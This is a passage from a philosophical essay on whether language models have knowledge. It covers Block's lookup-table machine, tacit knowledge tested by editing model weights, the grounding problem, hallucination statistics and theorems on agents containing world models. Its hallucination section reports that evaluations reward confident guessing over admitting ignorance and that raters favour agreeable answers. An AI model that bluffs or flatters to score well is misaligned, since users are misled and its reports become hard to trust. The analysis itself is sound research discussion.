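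The example also applies to knowledge. If the table includes conversations about Okayama, the machine will give correct directions from any hotel that the programmers thought of, and will correct a user who thinks the garden is in Kyoto. It has much of the range that Ryle asked for, at least in words, and an interpretationist could predict its replies by supposing that it knows the town and wants to help. The example is also a problem for the link Cappelen and Dever draw between answering and knowing. They could say that discovering the table would be strong evidence against knowledge, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim that their conclusions don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works inside.

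The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block reports an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right, since one conceivable exception would refute the claim that knowledge just *is* the ability to give good answers. But someone might claim only that anything in the actual world with a wide enough range of abilities has knowledge. The machine is not a counterexample to this claim, and its size helps to explain why the claim is plausible, since a system of any practical size must produce most of its answers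 in some other way.

A defender of the ability view could therefore add that the system must avoid this explosion in the number of stored replies. Block points out that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on the system's internal processes. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that a system whose inputs and outputs are organised like those of a human brain could have a conscious, intelligent mind whatever its internal structure.

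Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some of their training text, but can hold only a limited amount and also produce text that wasn't in it. Language models are therefore not Block's machine, because they can't contain a complete table. This doesn't show how a model produces any particular answer, and a model could still have memorised its answers about Paris one by one.

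### Answers that share a source

A system may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its outputs fit it. It may instead contain an explicit statement of the rule and look it up, as some older AI programs did. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described a middle position he called tacit knowledge, in which the system stores no statement of the rule but a single internal cause accounts for all the outputs the rule covers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this idea to language models.

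Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do. Where several pairs of inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, one mechanism must produce all the outputs. Those inputs must also share some property that triggers the mechanism.

Suppose a network correctly completes five prompts about Paris and Berlin. An experimenter then changes the internal state that produced its first answer, so that the answer becomes "Berlin".

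| Prompt | Original answer | After the change, if answers about the tower share a source | After the change, if each answer is stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| On the way to the Eiffel Tower, you pass | the Seine | the Brandenburg Gate | the Seine |
| The Sacré-Cœur is in | Paris | Paris | Paris |
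| The Brandenburg Gate is in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The two networks behaved identically before the change, so only the intervention reveals the difference. The fourth row matters as much as the second, because the answer about the Sacré-Cœur was also "Paris" but depends on a different fact and should stay the same. If it changed too, the experimenter would have altered something broader than the tower's location.

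Block's machine fails this test. If someone changed "Paris" to "Berlin" in one stored conversation, the others would still place the tower in Paris. The programmers' answers had a common source in what they knew, but that source is not in the machine.

Davies thought that networks of this kind couldn't meet his third condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no identical property. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, since language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this can lead the network to process them in the same way. But similar inputs don't guarantee a shared mechanism, so her case depends on experiments that alter the network.

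Budding's main evidence comes from work by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where they edited the weights to replace one fact with another. The model usually gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin may also describe the walk there as passing the Brandenburg Gate.

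Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. More recent work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Goldstein and Levinstein cite, found that the same core features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese. Separate parts of the network produce the words at the end. We would expect this if answers in all three languages had a common source.

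Having a shared source requires less than having a model of the world. A network could use one state linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris under every wording, without representing how far the tower is from anything else. Ryle required even less, since he denied that there had to be any such inner cause. But a shared source explains why an ability extends to new cases, which a list of past successes can't do.

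Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, and her own example gives a reason to doubt that it does. After the edit, the network's answers about the tower still share a source and fit together, but they are false. Davies's conditions describe how a system holds an answer. For the network to know where the tower is, the answer must also be true, and the network must hold it because of where the tower actually is.

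## The case that language models do not know anything

Many critics of language models think that a network's answers, even when right, aren't connected to the world in the way knowledge requires. Their three main arguments are that a system trained on text never learns what words are about, that its training rewards likely sentences rather than true ones, and that any correct answers it gives are only luck.

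### Whether text can teach what words mean

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Bender and Koller argue that its messages have no meaning of their own, because the octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts and isn't trying to tell anyone anything. They think a language model is in the same position.

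Bender and Koller also expected the castaways to detect the octopus, because it would have no suitable reply if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. In this version, the argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing, because even perfect replies would mean something only to the people who read them.

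Knowing that a garden is in Okayama requires some state or sentence that is about the garden. If the argument succeeds and nothing in a chatbot is about anything, the chatbot has no beliefs and, like a guidebook, knows no facts.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about older AI programs. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up any symbol but will find only more symbols. Language models represent words by vectors, or lists of numbers, but a similarity between two lists doesn't connect either of them to the things the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem and distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding".

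| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images of dogs, or other sensory representations in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, and the second representation needs explaining as much as the first. An image of a dog inside a computer is one more representation, so giving a language model a camera or a robot body would not be enough, and they think it isn't necessary either.

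Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding, which are close to Dretske's. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information. A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts are about uranium because they learned of it from others.

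The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects states for predicting text. Like Williams, they look to later training on people's rankings of answers. They imagine judges who always prefer the answer with more truth and fewer falsehoods. An internal state that tracks the facts helps produce the answers these judges prefer. Training keeps the state for that reason, so it acquires the function of tracking those facts. It can have this function even if the model sometimes gets things wrong, as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where the best way to predict the next move is to keep track of the board.

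The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when models are already impressive before they undergo it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having meaning does not depend on being impressive, since many simple animals have states with meaning. Suppose, though, that an untrained network started, by chance, with exactly the same weights as a finished chatbot. It would answer every question in the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, on their view, its states would represent nothing, because no training had selected them. Anyone who thinks that knowledge is an ability will find this hard to accept, because the two systems have the same abilities.

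Others object for different reasons. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem is still unsolved. The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill doubt that reference matters so much. According to Millière and Buckner, they point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings without clear referents, and conclude that meaning comes largely from a concept's relations to other concepts, many of which can be found in text.

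Another reply to Bender and Koller relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names rather than on training history. Kripke argued that someone can refer to a person while knowing almost nothing true about them, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since somebody first gave it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words could refer this way too, if the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can have that intention, or needs to. This seems a good reply to the claim that the words are meaningless. But the words in a guidebook also refer to real places, so the reply does little to show that the model knows anything.

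Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models know or understand anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding does at least remove one reason for ruling out knowledge in advance. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might be about features of the world that people have no concepts for. The model's words could then be a poor guide to what its states represent.

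### Whether training aims at truth

A system could use words meaningfully without regard for whether its sentences are true. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" and autocomplete engines, labels that *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) collects along with many similar ones. The argument behind these labels is that believing something means taking it to be true, so a state that has no function of being true isn't a belief. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people write, whether or not they are right. If the rest of its training doesn't reward truth either, then a chatbot that says the garden is in Okayama believes this no more than an actor believes a line in a play. If the argument succeeds, the chatbot has no beliefs. It then has no knowledge either, unless Radford was right that people can know things they don't believe.

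*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* replies that people mostly write sentences to state facts, so what is likely and what is true largely coincide. This explains why models are often right, but it doesn't show that anything in them has the function of being right, as Williams's example of Poland's capital illustrates.

Later training provides a better reply, because raters and automatic checks can reward an answer for being correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite several methods of this kind that have made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

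According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. Later training therefore seems to give a model several aims, including truth. Truth should matter most where a program can check the answers and least where raters can't tell whether they are true. If so, the critics are wrong to say that nothing in the system aims at truth, although much of its training does, as they say, aim at something else.

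### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Engineers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer. That conclusion is reasonable for Kalai's birthday, but it doesn't extend to questions that a model answers the same way every time.

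Errors in the training text are only part of the explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the text were true. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, they show that

error rate ≳ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text

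The reasoning draws on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthdays it mentions only once. Then about a fifth of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never mentions. A network that imitates the text well will supply dates for these people too, and each date has about one chance in 365 of being right. The network should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Countries' capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. By the same reasoning, the garden chatbot should do well with Koraku-en and badly with a garden that only one web page mentions.

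This result follows from a more general one. One can use a network to test whether a sentence is valid by checking whether the network gives it more than some threshold probability. If this test misclassifies 10% of a mixture that is half valid sentences and half errors, the network will generate errors at least about 20% of the time. The proof assumes that the network is calibrated, meaning here that it gives likely sentences about as much total probability as they really have. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, since a network that was too confident overall could reduce its loss by becoming less confident.

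Engineers could later teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests they use to compare models mostly discourage this. Let *p* be the probability that a guess is right and *L* the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, then

expected score of a guess = *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, only when it is above 75%. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala adds that later training destroys the calibration that pretraining produced if it treats "I don't know" as an error.

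To see how much guessing matters, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They then added a simple check. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
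|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Companies have since released stronger models, and most everyday questions are less obscure than these. The effect of the check matters more for the argument about belief. With the check, GPT-5 gave 30 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only 7 points fewer right ones. A model's behaviour therefore contains evidence about which of its answers are guesses, even though its ordinary replies sound equally confident.

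Models can also do much better when the instructions allow them to decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, with instructions to answer "NA" for any species they didn't know. The models described a nonexistent species 33.6% of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. GPT-5 answered correctly 97.5% of the time. A model that said "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on this test, but GPT-5 doesn't do that, since it attempted many of the factual questions.

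According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, one mathematical argument shows that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The two claims are compatible if the proof counts a refusal as a failure to match. Either way, a system that is wrong about some things can still know others.

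Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams that don't penalise wrong answers. The comparison supports Cappelen and Dever's point that blunders don't show the absence of a mind. But confident falsehoods are a sign that a model's assertions can be poor evidence of what it believes, so a single confident answer, even a true one, doesn't establish that the model believes it.

### True beliefs that may not be knowledge

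A critic can accept that a model has true beliefs but deny that it knows anything, because beliefs from an unreliable process may be true only by luck. No definition of knowledge is generally accepted, so Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions into conditions that researchers could test on a language model. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate a plain-language version of each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

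| Definition | What a model must do to know a proposition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be right and confident about it, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Be right and confident, for reasons that people can at least partly trace | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
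| Knowledge as basic | Have it in a store of known propositions | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Be right and confident, with truth as its only aim | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | Probably be right about it and about the relevant things that follow | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. They concluded that it doesn't meet the true-belief definition, because its other answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals. But when they asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model correctly described platypuses as unusual mammals that lay eggs, so it meets the justified-belief definition.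 They thought it also meets the useful-prediction definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

The failure seems to be more the definition's fault than the model's. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals generally don't, and they can go on saying it after they learn about platypuses. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who accepts the basic assumptions of arithmetic doesn't already believe every theorem that follows from them.

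Of the 105 survey respondents, about 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. They also answered more general questions, and many were undecided.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

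Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists surveyed denied that non-human entities can know things, so most of those who said no about language models must have had reasons specific to the models. However, the sample was small and consisted of volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists. Fierro and colleagues published the results in October 2024, so the answers about what models know "now" concern systems that are long out of date.

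Reliability is easier to measure than virtue. About 72% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave to the factual questions were right, rising to about 87% with the consistency check. For GPT-5, the figure rises from 53% to 75%. A process reliabilist would probably say that GPT-5 without the check was not justified in its answers to these questions. But that doesn't settle whether it knows the capital of France, because models are far more reliable about facts that appear often in their training text. It would be strange to deny that a person or a model knows a capital just because they guess at birthdays.

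Even a fairly reliable process can produce a true belief by luck, as Gettier's cases show. Suppose the garden in Okayama and the one in Tokyo both close at five in winter, but the Okayama garden stays open until six in summer. In December, a visitor asks the chatbot when the Okayama garden closes. The network confuses the two gardens, draws on accurate pages about the Tokyo one, and answers "five o'clock". The answer is true, and the process that produced it is usually right about famous gardens. But the chatbot doesn't know when the Okayama garden closes, because its sources concern the wrong garden, much as Smith's evidence in one of Gettier's cases concerned the wrong man.

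Not all the definitions handle this case well. Someone who traced the answer to an official page, without noticing which garden the page described, might call the belief justified. Requiring that the model aim only at truth doesn't rule the case out either, since a system can aim at truth and still confuse two gardens. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose account of virtue Fierro and colleagues adapted, rules it out with the stricter requirement that the believer reach the truth because of the virtuous act and not by accident.

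Researchers can test for this sort of luck. They could ask the same question in July to see whether the chatbot still answers five, or change the internal state that holds the Tokyo garden's hours to see whether the answer about Okayama changes with it. Fierro and colleagues describe a related method from 2024, in which Eden Biran and colleagues excluded answers that a model could get right without a crucial part of the question. For example, a model might correctly name Tokyo as the capital of the country that contains Koraku-en. If it still answers "Tokyo" when the garden's name is missing from the question, the original answer was probably a guess.

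An argument from luck can therefore prove only that a model's lucky answers express true beliefs that are not knowledge. A chatbot would not be lucky in this way if it gave the right closing times for both gardens in both seasons, and if its answers about each garden depended on information about that garden.

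## Whether competent behaviour requires an internal model

A chatbot might be able to give the right closing times for both gardens in every season with or without a model of the gardens. A theorem from 1970 seemed to prove that competent behaviour requires an internal model, while a well-known robotics project seemed to show that it doesn't.

### The good regulator and the robot without a map

The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered regulators, which act on a system to keep an outcome steady. For a thermostat, the system's state S might be the weather, the regulator's action R the amount of heating, and the outcome Z the temperature of the room. They counted a regulator as successful if it made the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

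H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the regulator's actions in a given state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, in one of which the regulator chooses between two actions with equal probability. One outcome then occurs five times in six and another once in six, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero. A successful regulator must therefore produce just one outcome in each state. It might still alternate between two actions that have the same result,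 but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. In the simplest successful regulators, each state of the system determines a single action.

Conant and Ashby called a regulator of this kind a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. The proof supports a much weaker conclusion. A rule that gives one action for each state is a policy, and it needn't predict anything. Harwood points out that it may even give the same action for every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly, so the regulator never has to infer anything. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would meet it.

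In robotics, *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) took the opposite view. Brooks built robots from parallel layers, each linking perception directly to action, and they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He advised using the world as its own model. A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need a record of where the chairs are, so an outdated record can't mislead it when someone moves a chair. According to the University at Buffalo's notes on Brooks, he thought representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer".

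These robots are good evidence that some useful behaviour doesn't require a map. But an office robot of 1991 had only a few things to do, and could do most of them by reacting to what was nearby. An agent with many different goals, some of which needed long plans, might need a map.

### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about agents of that more general kind. They define a world model as a transition model, which estimates the probability of each result of an action. They do not count a fixed rule that maps states to actions as meaningful evidence of a model, so they have to prove more than Conant and Ashby did.

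The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

The simplest goals are to reach a given state, or to take a given action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these as sub-goals in a fixed order, and a goal may also allow alternatives. For example, a factory owner might tell a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

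The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal up to depth *n*. If the best agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

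The proof gives the agent a choice between two tasks and uses only its first move. For example, suppose a delivery robot is at a heavy door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push and then swings shut. A tester who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then open the door at most *k* times in ten pushes, or turn right and then open it more than *k* times in ten pushes. The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so its best strategy is to choose the task it is more likely to complete.

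| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | First move of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when *k* reaches 3, so the tester estimates the probability as 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely task if that task is at least half as likely as the other. This agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the tester can recover the whole transition model without looking inside the agent.

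More pushes give a finer estimate. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first turn adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The theorem gives this limit on the error:

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 at a depth of 101 and 0.05 at a depth of 401. An agent that falls as much as 99% short of the best still reveals the probability to within 0.10 if it maintains that standard up to a depth of 5,001. For agents that rarely fail, the error shrinks faster than in this formula.

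The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, the error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.5 could be nearly 0.02, twice the probability that the door opens. An agent can therefore meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

The door robot has to choose its first turn before it has pushed the door, and nothing it can sense at that moment shows how often the door will open. Constant sensing, which worked well for Brooks's robots, therefore doesn't help with this choice. If the robot regularly chooses well, its policy must already reflect how often the door opens.

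The tasks in the proof are questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that does them well has the answers. An agent might also do well at the tasks people usually give it and fail at these. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably also work, but they haven't identified which everyday tasks would. Until someone does, the theorem can't be used to infer a transition model from an ordinary record of success, such as a coding agent's.

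### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful limit for agents whose goals have a depth of 1, meaning that every goal concerns only the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove separately that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about any transition probability, so no other method could recover these probabilities from the policy. The agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how good it is. Pushing may be the best way to get the door open at the next step whether it works 30% or 90% of the time.

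Dretske's rat is in a similar position when it presses the bar because the light is on, and so is a robot that turns away from whatever is in front of it. Brooks was therefore right about a large class of behaviour, and his robots are not counterexamples to the theorem.

### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for three of the amounts of training.

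| Maximum depth of the test goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The estimates were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average, which suggests that the method can work on real systems with uneven abilities, even where the proof does not cover them.

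But these agents already contained an explicit transition model, learned from the random steps, and chose their actions by planning with it. The experiment shows that a tester can recover a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one as they become more capable. Errors in the agents' models probably also explain why goals deeper than 50 helped so little, since a tester can't extract more accuracy than the agent's model has.

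### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

If an agent chooses partly at random, the tester looks at which first move is more probable. This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose at random on every either-or goal would still pick the better task half the time, so it could achieve a failure rate of 0.5 without revealing anything. Even below one half, the limit on the estimate's error is looser for agents that randomise. With a true probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.25 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

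Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The goal "open the door exactly three times in ten" can be met by 120 different orders of success and failure. The new proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as opening the door on the first push or failing several times in a row. If each push has a 0.3 chance of opening the door, a perfect agent would bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one success, but on one success over four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices tell the tester that the chance lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

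The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent has to make only one informed choice, its first move. It can then move at random and still do as well as any other agent on the goals in the proof, because there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the door. The result might not hold if slowness were penalised.

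The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Goals about observations seem more natural for an animal or a robot that judges its success by its own senses, and Cifuentes leaves open how much a tester could recover in that case.

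### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Conant and Ashby wanted a result about every good regulator, including simple ones that don't plan. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result by changing what it means to have a model.

Their agent has an internal state, which determines its action. After each action, it receives a sensor reading and moves to a new internal state. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good combinations include a set that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

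The observer can treat this set as a list of the agent's beliefs. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After each action and reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief, the action and the reading leave possible. It may also include states they rule out, as if the agent had forgotten something. The beliefs always imply that things are as the observer takes the agent to want them.

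A thermostat shows how little this requires. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20°C or below and off at 23°C or above, and the observer counts 19°C to 25°C as good. Two of the sets that the observer could choose give these beliefs:

| State of the heater | Ascribed belief, smaller set | Ascribed belief, larger set |
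|---|---|---|
| On | It is 20, 21 or 22°C | It is between 19 and 24°C |
| Off | It is 21, 22 or 23°C | It is between 20 and 25°C |

If the heater is on at 22°C, the next reading is 23°C and the heater goes off. Under the smaller set, the thermostat's belief changes to "21, 22 or 23°C", which is true but no longer specifies the exact reading. Both columns fit the thermostat equally well, and the observer has to choose between them.

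A doorstop, an even simpler case, has only one internal state, so the observer can interpret it as always believing that all is well. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose ascribed beliefs would change as the evidence ruled out suspects. They regard the doorstop's model as trivial, and therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone building a regulator should begin by building a model.

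Virgo and colleagues agree with Brooks that the observer supplies the representations, but they add, following Dennett, that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. However, their theorem also applies to doorstops, so it can't show that success requires knowledge. An interpretationist would ask whether the ascribed beliefs help anyone predict what the system does, and for a doorstop they don't.

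### Models that an outsider can recover and models that an agent uses

The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover are facts about the environment, so they don't depend on an observer's choices in this way. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

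Two door robots could make the same choices by different methods. One stores the number 0.3 and calculates which task is more likely. The other has a list of which way to turn for each value of *k*. The tester would recover 0.3 from both. If an engineer changed the first robot's number to 0.6, it would start turning right for *k* = 3, 4 and 5 as well, because all its choices depend on that number. The second robot stores no such number, so the engineer would have to rewrite those three entries one by one.

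A list that covered only the goals in the proof need not be very long. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and at a depth of 101 the tester needs at most about fifty either-or goals for each. A list of 100,000 first moves, plus directions for getting from any state to any other, would cover them all. So even excellent performance on these goals wouldn't show that the agent used a transition model.

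The theorem as stated, however, concerns an agent that is competent at every goal up to a given depth. In the same environment, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ goals with two alternatives and a depth of only 3. No real system could store a separate answer to each, just as none could store Block's table of conversations. An agent that could handle them all would have to work out most of its answers from something more compact, and a transition model is an obvious candidate.

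An agent may also use a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If it plans badly, the tester may be unable to recover the model from its choices, although someone who examined its internal states might find it. And an agent may plan well with a wrong model. If a robot took the probability to be 0.6 and chose accordingly, the tester would infer 0.6. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model, including its errors, if the agent pursues its goals well by the standards of that model. The tester then has to check separately whether the model is accurate.

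These distinctions matter for an agent like Dreamer 4, which practised Minecraft inside a learned world model that engineers could delete after training. Its policy aimed at obtaining diamonds, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could recover the workings of the game from it. If a policy could handle every goal up to a great depth, an outsider could recover the transition probabilities from it even after the world model was deleted. Such an agent would still know how its world works if knowledge is an ability, but if knowledge is an internal model, the answer depends on whether some state inside the policy represented those probabilities and controlled its choices. Researchers can test for such a state by altering the network's internal activity.

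## Whether information found inside a network is used by it

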